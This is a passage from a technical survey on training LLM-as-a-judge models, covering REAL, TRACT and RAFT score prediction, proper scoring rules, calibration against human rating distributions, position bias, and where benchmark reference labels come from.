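Because ∇π = π × ∇log π, this equals the average, over explanations that the judge writes, of

r(θ, x, c) × ∇log π(c | x) + ∇r(θ, x, c)

The part with ∇log π(c | x) is the usual reinforcement-learning update, which makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The part with ∇r takes the explanation as given and improves the score that follows it:

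∇r = −2 × (ŷ − y*) × Σ k × ∇π(k | x, c) + λ × ∇log π(y* | x, c)

TRACT already trains the score in this way. What REAL adds is the update to the explanations.

A reward based on probabilities can also distinguish between explanations that an ordinary reward treats as equal. For example, if the label is 5, the judge might put 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 after one explanation, and 80% on 5 and 20% on 4 after another. The mode score is 5 both times, so an accuracy reward is 1 for both, and a squared-error reward on the mode score is 0 for both. Reinforcement learning of this type compares the rewards of different explanations for the same answer, so the judge learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. REAL's rewards, with λ = 1, are −0.115 and −0.263. Only 0.03 of that difference comes from the squared error. The rest comes from the logarithm, which does not depend on how far the other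 scores are from the label.

Zhang and colleagues sample 16 explanations per answer and subtract the average of the other 15 rewards from each reward. They then divide each difference by the standard deviation of all 16 differences and clip the result to between −1 and 1. They weight the ∇r part by β = 0.01, although the derivation implies a weight of 1.

### REAL's results

The table shows average Pearson correlations on the same four benchmarks. All the judges report expected scores.

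| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.1 | 43.7 | 52.7 |
| RAFT, with GPT-4's explanations | 55.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| TRACT | 63.2 | 63.1 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy reward | 64.1 | 63.2 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward on the decoded score | 63.4 | – | – |
| REAL | 67.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |

On Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning started from the TRACT judge. Neither ordinary reward improved on that judge by even one point, while REAL improved on it by 4.7 points. On the Qwen models, REAL started from the RAFT judge. Zhang and colleagues did not have the computing power to run the other baselines on Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear how much of REAL's 8.4-point gain on that model an accuracy reward would also have achieved.

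The RAFT baseline used to evaluate REAL is weaker than the original RAFT method. On Mistral-7B, its results on all four benchmarks are identical to those Chiang and colleagues report for training on GPT-4's explanations without a second stage. Their version of RAFT without explanations reached 62.3. If the same is true for Qwen3-32B, the comparison with RAFT overstates REAL's advantage.

The reward's sensitivity to distance seems to explain less of the gain than its use of probabilities. JEPO, an earlier method, rewards explanations by the log-probability of the correct answer and ignores distance. Its developers had released no code, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which scored 66.3 on Mistral-7B. REAL scored 66.0 with the squared error alone and 67.9 with both terms. Either term alone beat the accuracy reward by about two points, and combining them added another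 1.6 to 1.9.

Other settings matter about as much. With 4 explanations per answer instead of 16, REAL averaged 63.7, barely above TRACT. With 8 explanations, it averaged 67.2 when trained only on answers for which only some explanations led to the right score, and 65.5 when trained on all answers. Setting β to 0, which removes the direct update to the score, still gave 67.3. The tables have no error bars, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

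TRACT outperforms REAL on Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source as the training data. Its Pearson correlation is higher for both Mistral-7B (93.9 against 93.2) and Qwen3-8B (94.9 against 92.0), and so is its Spearman correlation.

| Benchmark | Base model | RAFT | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 70.8 | 86.5 | 91.7 |
| FLASK | 60.4 | 52.9 | 58.6 |
| Vicuna Bench | 57.4 | 52.0 | 60.7 |
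| MT-Bench | 46.8 | 59.6 | 69.1 |

On FLASK, the base model ranked answers better than either trained judge. REAL still had a higher Pearson correlation than the base model (58.9 against 54.3), so its scores had a stronger linear relationship with the labels even though their order was slightly worse. Without Feedback Bench, the average rank correlation is 54.9 for the base model, 54.8 for RAFT and 62.8 for REAL, so only REAL improved ranking overall on data unlike its training data.

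REAL also takes more compute to train than TRACT. Training took about 100 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 500 for the 32-billion-parameter one, on top of the fine-tuning that produced the starting judge. TRACT took about 100 hours on a single, less powerful GPU, not counting the time to generate the explanations.

### Squared error and Pearson correlation

These methods minimise squared error, but researchers usually rank judges by correlation. Correlation is calculated over a set of scores, so it cannot serve directly as the reward for one answer. Zhang and colleagues justify using squared error instead with a theorem that the score minimising expected squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the labels.

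The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Once the prompt x is fixed, the explanation c contains no further information about the label.
- The labels vary, and so does their conditional mean μ = E[y* | x, c], the average label for a given prompt and explanation.
- The judge's scores have a finite variance that is not zero.

The proof starts from the fact that ŷ depends only on x and c. Averaging over the possible labels for each prompt and explanation gives

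Cov(ŷ, y*) = Cov(ŷ, μ)

Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into

corr(ŷ, y*) = corr(ŷ, μ) × sd(μ) / sd(y*)

The judge does not affect the last fraction, so the correlation is highest when corr(ŷ, μ) = 1, which requires ŷ = a × μ + b for some positive a. Squared error is lowest when ŷ = μ, the case where a = 1 and b = 0.

The last fraction also limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with the labels. If the labels have a variance of 1 and 0.36 of it comes from disagreement about the same answer, then μ has a variance of 0.64, and the correlation cannot exceed √0.64 = 0.8.

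The assumption about explanations holds when the judge writes them without seeing the label. It probably fails for the GPT-4 explanations in TRACT's first stage, if GPT-4 was given the score before writing them. A judge trained on such explanations learns an average that depends on information leaked from the label, which it won't have when it scores new responses.

The theorem supports using the expected score instead of the mode, but it gives no reason to prefer squared error to cross-entropy. A judge with the lowest possible cross-entropy predicts the true label distribution, so its expected score is also μ.

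Away from the optimum, a lower squared error does not guarantee a higher correlation. Suppose the labels have a variance of 0.5. The judge from the first section that marks every answer one point too low has a perfect correlation but a squared error of 1. A judge whose scores stay close to the average label and vary only at random has a squared error of about 0.5 and a correlation near zero. In a milder case from REAL's ablations, raising β from 0.01 to 1 reduced the RMSE from 0.968 to 0.935 but also lowered the Pearson correlation from 67.9 to 66.7.

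### Scalar heads

A scalar head outputs the score directly as a number, without using score tokens. It works like the linear probes in the previous section, except that the developer trains it with squared error and often trains the rest of the model along with it.

Reward models, which supply the reward in much reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually have such a head but learn from pairwise preferences. If raters preferred answer X to answer Y, the usual loss is

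log(1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X)))

where r is the head's output. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, accordingly point out that these rewards are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. A reward of 2.3 says nothing about where an answer stands on a five-point rubric.

RAFT can be viewed as a scalar head. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" by the fixed weights 1 to 5, and gives every other token a weight of 0. Lukasik and colleagues tried learning these weights instead, but this did not reduce the error. RAFT's advantage seems to come from pretraining, during which the model learned to use digits. When training began from the pretrained Gemma-2 2B, the RMSE on wireless reviews was 0.47 for RAFT and 0.51 for the head. When it began from random weights, the RMSE was 1.85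 for RAFT and 0.94 for the head.

Better heads can reverse that result. RELISH leaves the language model frozen and trains a small module of about 3.5 million parameters. The module keeps a summary vector, updates it three times by attending to the activations of every input token, and converts it to a number. Across six datasets and four models, RELISH averaged a Pearson correlation of 72.9, compared with 66.1 for RAFT. A plain linear head averaged only 44.4, below the 55.0 of the same models without training, so the design of the head evidently matters a great deal. But RAFT was the best method when there were fewer than 256 training examples.

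It is not clear that RELISH would also make a better judge. Su and Lease tested it on sentence similarity, translation quality and statistical code. They mention judging as a possible extension. Their labels had three decimal places, so RAFT had to work with numbers several tokens long instead of single digits.

| | Score tokens (RAFT, TRACT, REAL) | Scalar head |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | limited by the lowest and highest token | any number |
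| Start of training | the model can already score | usually poor scores at first |
| Explanation | TRACT and REAL write one first | usually none |
| Score distribution | available, though squared error can distort it | none, unless the head has several outputs |
| Main costs | fine-tuning the model, and writing any explanation | training the head, and sometimes the model |

A developer who needs only a fast ranking and has plenty of labels loses little by choosing a head. Score tokens are more useful to a developer who wants to read the reasons for a score or send doubtful cases to human reviewers.

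### Scales beyond a single digit

In Zhang and colleagues' version of these methods, the expected score covers only the digits 0 to 9, because the judge can read all ten probabilities at one position. A score such as "70" may take two tokens, and its probability is then a product:

p("70") = p("7") × p("0" after "7")

On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge would have to evaluate 101 candidate scores. RAFT would also have to keep all these calculations in memory during training. Su and Lease note that long numbers therefore take a lot of memory.

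Zhang and colleagues suggest converting wide scales to the digit range instead. For labels from 1 to 100, the conversion and its inverse are

digit score = 9 × (label − 1) / 99

label = 1 + 11 × digit score

A label of 70 becomes 6.27 on the digit scale, and an expected score of 6.3 converts back to 70.3. The expected score can fall between digits, so the conversion loses no resolution, but an error of 0.1 on the digit scale becomes 1.1 points on the original one. No digit token corresponds to 6.27, so a developer would have to round the label for the logarithmic term in REAL's reward or set λ to 0. Zhang and colleagues describe the conversion but do not test it on a 100-point scale.

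They did test a similar conversion for pairwise judging. If two answers are scored from 1 to 5, subtracting the second score from the first gives a number from −4 to 4, and adding 5 gives a number from 1 to 9. A prediction above 5 then means the first answer is better. With Qwen3-1.7B, REAL chose the better answer slightly more often than TRACT on three benchmarks it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 76.9% against 75.6% on HHH Alignment, 76.3% against 75.6% on MT-Bench's human judgments, and 79.7% against 79.2% on Auto-J.

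RAFT's formula, like the G-Eval-style score, does not divide by the total probability of the score tokens, so probability on other tokens causes a different error. If the label is 4 and a judge puts 80% on "5" and 20% on a word that is not a score, the predicted score is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The loss is then zero, and training does not correct the mistake. Su and Lease warn that a low score from such a judge may reflect probability on non-score tokens instead of a poor answer. The developer therefore needs to divide by the total both in training and when using the judge.

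## Training a judge to predict how raters divide

A judge trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average rating, which can hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5, the judge's best prediction is 3, which no rater chose. A probabilistic judge is instead trained to predict the distribution of ratings over the scale or, when comparing two answers, the share of raters who prefer each one.

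### Doubt and disagreement

A probability of 0.7 that answer B is better can describe two situations. Suppose the answers give different solutions to the same equation. Only one is correct, so every careful rater would choose it, and the 0.7 reflects the judge's uncertainty about which one is right. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and a better judge would have less of it. Now suppose both answers correctly explain how vaccines work, A in two sentences and B in two pages, and 70% of raters prefer B. Even a judge with perfect knowledge of the raters should report 0.7, because the raters disagree. This is called aleatoric uncertainty.

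In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues aim at the second kind. They cite psychological research in which people with the same evidence reach different but coherent judgments, for example because they weigh safety and helpfulness differently. However, a single probability does not distinguish the two kinds. A judge may write 0.5 because it predicts that people will divide evenly or because it can't tell which answer is better. To show which, it would have to predict how likely each possible share of raters preferring one answer is. Li and colleagues decided against this because it would complicate training.

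### What a majority label discards

The majority label is "B" whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer answer B, so cross-entropy training pushes the judge's probability for B towards 1 in both cases. A probability of 1 is nearly right when 99% of raters prefer B, but 49 percentage points too high when 51% do.

When there are few raters, the majority label also depends on which raters were chosen. If 70% of a population prefers B, the majority of three random raters will prefer B 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven will do so 92% of the time. Adding raters therefore makes the label more stable, but moves the chance of a B label further from the population's 70%. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority of the 100 disagreed with the original majority label on 25% of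 the examples from one source and 32% from another, though the examples had been selected for further study.

These errors do not cancel out when a developer adds up verdicts. Suppose 60% of raters prefer model B's answer to every prompt in a test. A judge that always reports the majority view gives B a win rate of 100%, while a judge that reports the share of raters who prefer each answer gives it 60%. Li and colleagues used six judging methods to estimate how often one of two Gemma models won on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The voters gave the model a win rate of 43.4%, while the methods' estimates ranged from 30.8% to 74.0%. The fine-tuned judges came closest, with a best estimate of 36.6%.

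Reward models can train on shares too, but they express disagreement only indirectly. In the usual model, the share of raters who prefer B is

1 / [1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))]

where r is the reward. A 99/1 split requires a reward gap of 4.6, and a 51/49 split a gap of 0.04. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out, the model can represent a divided vote only by shrinking the gap. Two nearly identical answers therefore look the same as two that people love or hate. Fang and colleagues give each answer a variance as well as an average reward. Pairwise votes alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted shares unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per answer, showing whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality, are enough to fix the values.

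### Ten labels per prompt or one

Li and colleagues define the target preference distribution p*(x) as the average of p_h(x) over the population, where p_h(x) is the probability that rater h prefers B in comparison x. When raters never change their minds, p*(x) is the fraction who prefer B. The judge reads the question and both answers, reasons first if prompted to, and writes its estimate as a number between 0 and 1.

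The supervised method needs several labels for each comparison. Li and colleagues average ten of them and train the judge to write the result. The average has a variance of

p* × (1 − p*) / 10

so if the true share is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.13, and averages of 0.7 or 0.9 are common. Cross-entropy also ignores how far a wrong number is from the target, as it does with score tokens.

This method would fail with one label per comparison, because the text to imitate would then be "1" or "0". A judge that had learned the pattern perfectly would write "1" under greedy decoding whenever most raters preferred B. For single labels, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. The judge writes a probability p, and its reward depends on one rater's choice y, which is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise:

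Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

logarithmic reward = y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

The logarithmic reward first limits p to between 0.001 and 0.999, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. A response without a valid number receives 0 under the Brier reward and ln 0.001, or −6.9, under the logarithmic one.

### Rewards for an honest probability

Both rewards are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Suppose 80% of raters prefer B. If the judge reports 0.8, its Brier reward is 0.96 when the label comes from one of these raters and 0.36 when it comes from one of the others:

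0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84

A report of 1.0 scores 1 against 80% of the raters and 0 against the rest, so its average score is 0.80. The last column of the table shows why the square matters.

| Judge's report | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward | 1 − distance from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | −1.38 | 0.80 |

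A reward based on plain distance is not proper, because it is highest for the exaggerated report of 1.0. An accuracy reward would be no better, since every report above 0.5 leads to the same verdict and the same reward of 0.80. The two proper rewards differ mainly in how much they penalize false certainty. Reporting 1.0 instead of 0.8 lowers the Brier reward by 0.04 and the logarithmic reward by 0.88.

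Li and colleagues prove that these rewards lead to the right answer in principle. Their consistency proposition concerns a judge that maximises the average reward over all comparisons and raters. Under the Brier reward, this judge reports p*(x) for almost every comparison. Under the logarithmic reward it does the same, except that shares below 0.001 or above 0.999 move to the nearest limit. For the Brier case, let P be the number the judge writes, which may vary between runs, and let s be the probability that it writes a valid number at all. The average reward for one comparison is

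s × [1 − p* × (1 − p*) − (E[P] − p*)² − Var(P)]

The judge cannot change p* × (1 − p*), which comes from disagreement among the raters. It can make the other two subtracted terms zero by always writing the same number, p*. The bracket is then positive, so the reward is highest when every response is valid and s = 1.

The proposition assumes that the model is flexible enough to write the right number for every comparison, consistently and in the right format, and that each label comes from a rater drawn at random from the target population. It describes the best possible judge, so it does not guarantee that training on a finite sample will produce that judge. It also leaves out the small penalty that Li and colleagues added in practice for moving away from the original model.

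### Results with simulated raters

Each method used 50,000 labels. The supervised method had 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and reinforcement learning had 50,000 prompts with one label each. The prompts came from the JudgeLM collection, with answers from 11 open models. The test set had another 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. Li and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and compared the trained models with several methods that need no fine-tuning, including temperature scaling.

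Temperature scaling is a form of post-hoc calibration, which corrects a model's probabilities after training. It divides all of the model's logits by a single number T, chosen to fit a separate set of labelled examples. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 in a two-way choice becomes 0.81, but the more probable answer stays the same.

The most direct test is the mean squared error between the judge's probability and the share among the ten labels. Li and colleagues also measure calibration in two ways. For expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the judge's verdicts into ten bins by confidence and calculate

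ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of verdicts in bin k and N is the total. If a judge is 90% confident in 100 verdicts and 80 of them are correct, the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and a label of 0 or 1. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement with majority | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: Brier score | Qwen: squared error |
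|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities ("logits") | 0.1162 | 80.7% | 0.1285 | 0.1416 | 0.1775 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.0827 | 0.1224 | 0.1173 |
| Supervised | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.0972 | 0.1257 | 0.1143 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.1033 | 82.1% | 0.1111 | 0.1332 | 0.1033 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1141 | 0.1173 | 0.1192 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0879 | 0.0946 | 0.0893 |

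The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. It also beat the logarithmic reward on every measure, probably because, as Li and colleagues suggest, the logarithmic reward's heavy penalty for false certainty made training less stable. Still, an error of 0.0764 means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Sampling noise in the ten test labels explains at most about a third of that squared error, since a judge that knew the true share would have an average squared error of at most 0.025.

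Much of the improvement does not require fine-tuning. Temperature scaling alone achieved 81% of the reduction in squared error for Gemma and 68% for Qwen, and it had a lower squared error than three of the four fine-tuned Gemma judges. It also had the lowest ECE for Gemma, 0.0827 against 0.0879 for the best fine-tuned judge, although Li and colleagues write that their methods outperform the baselines on all metrics. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in matching the majority's verdict. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward raised Gemma's agreement with the majority by more than six points, whereas temperature scaling cannot reverse a verdict.

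### Calibration against a majority verdict

The small difference in ECE is weak evidence in either direction because Li and colleagues reduced each group of ten labels to a majority verdict, and skipped ties, before they computed the ECE and the Brier score. If 70% of raters prefer B in each of 100 pairs, the majority label is always "B", which leaves out the 30% who did not prefer B.

| Judge's report for every pair | Squared error against the share | ECE against the majority | Brier score against the majority |
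|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The judge that predicts the raters' split exactly looks badly calibrated, while the one that ignores 30% of the raters looks perfectly calibrated. Squared error against the actual share of raters therefore better measures what these judges were trained to do.

The same problem affects calibration itself. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on artificial data in which one group of examples had a 70/30 label split. They then fitted a temperature to the majority labels. The fitted value, 0.62, made the model more confident. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against labels drawn from the real split rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. More flexible methods did no better, because they were also fitted to the majority labels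 rather than the real split.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, confirmed the pattern with human labels, testing nine combinations of model and dataset in which many people had labeled each item. In all nine, the model's predictions matched the raters' distribution better when the temperature was fitted to that distribution than when it was fitted to single labels. On the language tasks, the temperature fitted to the distribution was roughly 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single labels. These models were image classifiers and language classifiers of at most 340 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for judges.

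Avoiding the problem doesn't necessarily require more labels. Tao and colleagues found that fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen rater's label per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution. Li and colleagues' single-label training relies on the same principle. A single label is weak evidence of how raters divide on that comparison, but over thousands of comparisons the disagreements appear in the right proportion.

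### Position bias

Li and colleagues tested position bias by running every comparison in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same. To measure the size of the bias as well, let p₁ be the judge's probability for the answer in second place, and p₂ its probability for whichever answer is second after the swap. An unbiased judge's two probabilities add up to 1, so the deviation is

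|p₁ + p₂ − 1|

A judge that gives the second answer 0.7 both times has a deviation of 0.4.

| Method | Gemma: consistency | Gemma: deviation | Qwen: consistency | Qwen: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 79.6% | 0.191 | 65.3% | 0.339 |
| Temperature scaling | 79.6% | 0.124 | 64.9% | 0.195 |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 0.188 | 82.8% | 0.183 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 78.0% | 0.229 | 83.4% | 0.165 |
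| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 89.3% | 0.103 | 90.1% | 0.096 |

The Brier-trained judges did best on both measures, although they still changed their verdict on about one pair in ten. Deviation alone can be misleading, since a judge that always reports 0.5 has zero deviation. This explains how temperature scaling reduced Gemma's deviation by a third without making its verdicts more consistent. Another method, contextual calibration, estimates a judge's bias by giving it an empty example. It reduced deviation from 0.339 to 0.247 for Qwen but increased it from 0.191 to 0.320 for Gemma.

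It is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the preference distribution. Li and colleagues added a copy of every training pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed, which teaches a judge directly that order does not matter. They did not train a judge without these copies or an ordinary judge with them. The copies were not enough on their own, since Gemma's supervised judge with reasoning was less consistent than the untrained model. A user can also remove the deviation from any judge by calling it twice, once with each order, and averaging the probabilities.

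### Questions with one right answer

When one answer is correct and the other is wrong, the ideal share is 0 or 1. Li and colleagues tested whether learning about disagreement makes a judge worse at such questions, using JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The Brier-trained Gemma was right on 46.6% of pairs and Qwen on 44.9%. Gemini-1.5-pro was right on 44.6%, GPT-4o on 50.9%, and Skywork-Critic-8B, which was trained on much more data, on 53.4%. On reasoning pairs, Gemma's 55.1% was the highest of any judge compared.

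Li and colleagues conclude that the training does not harm performance on objective tasks. The trained judges score competitively with other judges of similar size. But the published comparison omits the scores of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B before training, so we cannot tell from it whether their accuracy rose or fell.

### Where the labels came from

The raters in the main experiment were seven personas played by Gemini-2.5-Flash. An "everyday user" made up 40% of the population, and the other six, who included a safety advocate, an arts critic and a champion of concise writing, made up 10% each. The judge therefore learns how one model's choices vary with the persona it is told to play. The shares also depend on the weights, so giving more weight to the champion of concise writing would have moved them towards shorter answers.

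This choice allowed Li and colleagues to collect about 110,000 labels, which would have been expensive to buy from people. Their method does not depend on simulated raters, and the judges also did well on PandaLM's human-labelled test. But the squared errors in the table above measure agreement with simulated raters only, and the same simulation supplied both the training and the test labels. The methods without fine-tuning were not fitted to Gemini's preferences, except through the temperature. A fairer comparison would include a judge fine-tuned on the same 50,000 labels to write "A" or "B". Cross-entropy on individual raters' labels is a proper scoring rule, so this judge's token probabilities should also approach the preference distribution.

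The experiment also does not show that reinforcement learning is a better method than supervised training, because the judges trained by reinforcement learning saw ten times as many different prompts. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to this diversity. They also trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts that the supervised judge had used, with all ten labels. This judge did better than the untrained model but worse than the version trained on 50,000 prompts. For a fixed number of labels, it seems better to label more prompts than to label each one repeatedly. However, reinforcement learning used far more computing, since it generated 32 responses per prompt, at least 1.6 million in all.

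### Learning from human distributions

Chen and colleagues trained judges on the labels of real raters, including ratings from 1 to 5. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at the conference NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, they compare the judge's score distribution q with the raters' distribution p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

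KL = Σ p(k) × ln[p(k) / q(k)]

The divergence between the judge's predicted distribution and the raters' distribution is zero when the two match and grows quickly when the judge gives almost no probability to a rating that people chose. The loss gives this term a weight of 0.8 and ordinary cross-entropy on the majority label a weight of 0.2. Because a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of how the population would rate, the method also searches within a fixed distance of the observed distribution for the one that gives the highest loss, and trains the judge on that.

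Unlike Li and colleagues, they included a judge trained on majority labels from the same data. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on sentence inference (SNLI), summary ratings (SummEval) and pairwise preferences (MT-Bench). Accuracy is the share of items where the judge's most probable label matched the most common human label.

| Training | SNLI: KL | SNLI: accuracy | SummEval: KL | SummEval: accuracy | MT-Bench: KL | MT-Bench: accuracy |
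|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 83.1% | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Majority labels | 0.72 | 92.6% | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Distributions | 0.31 | 93.0% | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.68 | 63.6% |

Training on majority labels alone achieves most of the reduction in divergence between the judge and the raters (95% of it on SummEval). Training on distributions then brings the judge noticeably closer to the raters, mainly by predicting their disagreement better. Its verdicts change little, and accuracy rises by less than one point.

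The SummEval figures need some caution. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's ratings as coming from both experts and crowdworkers. Lyu and colleagues found that the five crowd ratings were identical in 807 of 1,600 records and that the average crowd rating was almost unrelated to the experts' ratings, so they used only the three expert ratings.

### Proper scores for rating scales

Human-Residual Steering, the method that Lyu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, leaves the judge's weights unchanged. A small trained module reads the activations at one layer and adds a correction to them, and the rest of the model then computes a new score distribution. For ordered scales, the module trains on the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that takes distance into account. On a 1–5 scale with a rating y, it is

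RPS = Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]², for k from 1 to 4

where F(k) is the judge's total probability for scores up to k, and 1(y ≤ k) equals 1 if the rating is at most k and 0 otherwise. The table compares it with cross-entropy and the squared error of the expected score when the rating is 4.

| Judge's distribution | Cross-entropy | Squared error of the expected score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
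| 60% on 4, 40% on 5 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60% on 4, 40% on 1 | 0.51 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| 50% on 3, 50% on 5 | infinite | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the ranked probability score both distinguishes between the first two judges and penalises the third. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, training the judge with this score instead of cross-entropy brought its predictions closer to the human distribution in 39 of 42 comparisons.

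### Fine-tuning against calibration on human ratings

Lyu and colleagues compared several ways to match human distributions on 14 benchmarks. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.83 when they do not overlap. The fine-tuned judge is their own version of Chen and colleagues' method, whose code was not available. Dirichlet calibration is similar to temperature scaling but more flexible. It can move probability from one score to another, for example to correct a judge that always marks one point too low. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

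| Method | All 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI | HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | SummEval (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.542 | 0.772 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | 0.469 | 0.622 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.448 | 0.209 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.432 | 0.159 |
| Fine-tuning on distributions | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.417 | 0.179 |

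Fine-tuning performed best on average, and steering came close with about 1/88 as many trained parameters. Both methods also brought the order of the judge's scores closer to that of the human ratings. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered labels, the Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.449 for the untrained judge, 0.579 with steering and 0.630 with fine-tuning.

These distances are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' squared errors, but the gains from calibration are. Temperature scaling achieved 81% of the improvement from fine-tuning on ChaosNLI, the same share as for Gemma in Li and colleagues' experiment, but only 39% on average over the 14 benchmarks. This is probably because temperature scaling can correct untrained judges' overconfidence but not their tendency to favour the wrong scores on rating scales. Dirichlet calibration can correct both faults, and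 it achieved 83% of the average improvement. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (November 2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, similarly found that calibrating a model trained on majority labels recovered most of the raters' distribution. But for emotion labels, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that even after calibration, the best general-purpose model remained well behind a fine-tuned one.

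A method can match the ratings closely without having learned which answers divide people. On SummEval's consistency ratings, about 85% of scores are 5. A method that ignored the summary and always predicted the usual mix of scores would do well there, which probably explains much of the fall from 0.772 to 0.209 with Dirichlet calibration. Most of the benchmarks also have only about three raters per item. If a population is evenly split between two ratings, three random raters will still all agree a quarter of the time, so even a perfect prediction would often appear wrong. ChaosNLI, with 100 raters per test item, gives the most reliable comparison, and the methods differ less there.

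Training a judge on one group of raters does not transfer well to another task. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one five-point benchmark and tested it on others, using the ranked probability score, on which lower is better. The untrained judge averaged 1.096. Fine-tuning reached 0.450 when the training and test data came from the same benchmark but only 0.786 when they did not. Dirichlet calibration transferred better, at 0.732. Which method does better also depends on the amount of data. With 100 labelled items from DynaSent, a sentiment dataset, calibration did slightly better than fine-tuning, with an average Brier score (also lower is better) of 0.501 against 0.510. With 1,000 items, fine-tuning did better, at 0.451 against 0.491.

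## Agreement with human raters

Many of the correlations in the previous sections measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. A judge trained on GPT-4's labels can agree more with GPT-4 without agreeing more with human raters, so what a reported gain means depends on whether the reference labels came from GPT-4 or from people.

### Who supplied the labels

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of the labels for most of the test sets researchers use for judges. The table adds PandaLM and BiGGen Bench, a fine-grained evaluation benchmark that Girrbach and colleagues used.

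| Test set | Size | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 1,000 scored answers | GPT-4 |
| Vicuna Bench | 320 scored answers | commercial models |
| MT-Bench, scored answers | 320 scored answers | commercial models |
| FLASK | about 2,000 scored answers | people and, separately, commercial models |
| BiGGen Bench | 2,780 human ratings, 68,805 model ratings | people and, separately, GPT-4 |
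| MT-Bench Human Judgment | 3,360 comparisons | people |
| HHH Alignment | 221 comparisons | people |
| Auto-J | 1,392 comparisons | people |
| PandaLM | about 1,000 comparisons | majority of three people |

The name "MT-Bench" covers two tests, one in which people chose between answers and one in which models scored single answers. A correlation on MT-Bench normally refers to the single-answer test.

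Feedback Bench is even further from human judgment than its GPT-4 labels suggest. Kim and colleagues built it in 2023 using the same procedure as for the Prometheus training data, so each label is the score that GPT-4 had to aim for when it wrote the answer. When a later version of GPT-4 graded the finished answers, its scores correlated with these labels at only 0.753. The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 reached 0.882, and TRACT, which trains on the same kind of data, reached 0.931. A small judge that beats GPT-4 on this test has probably learned how GPT-4 writes deliberately mediocre answers, which is of little use for grading ordinary answers.

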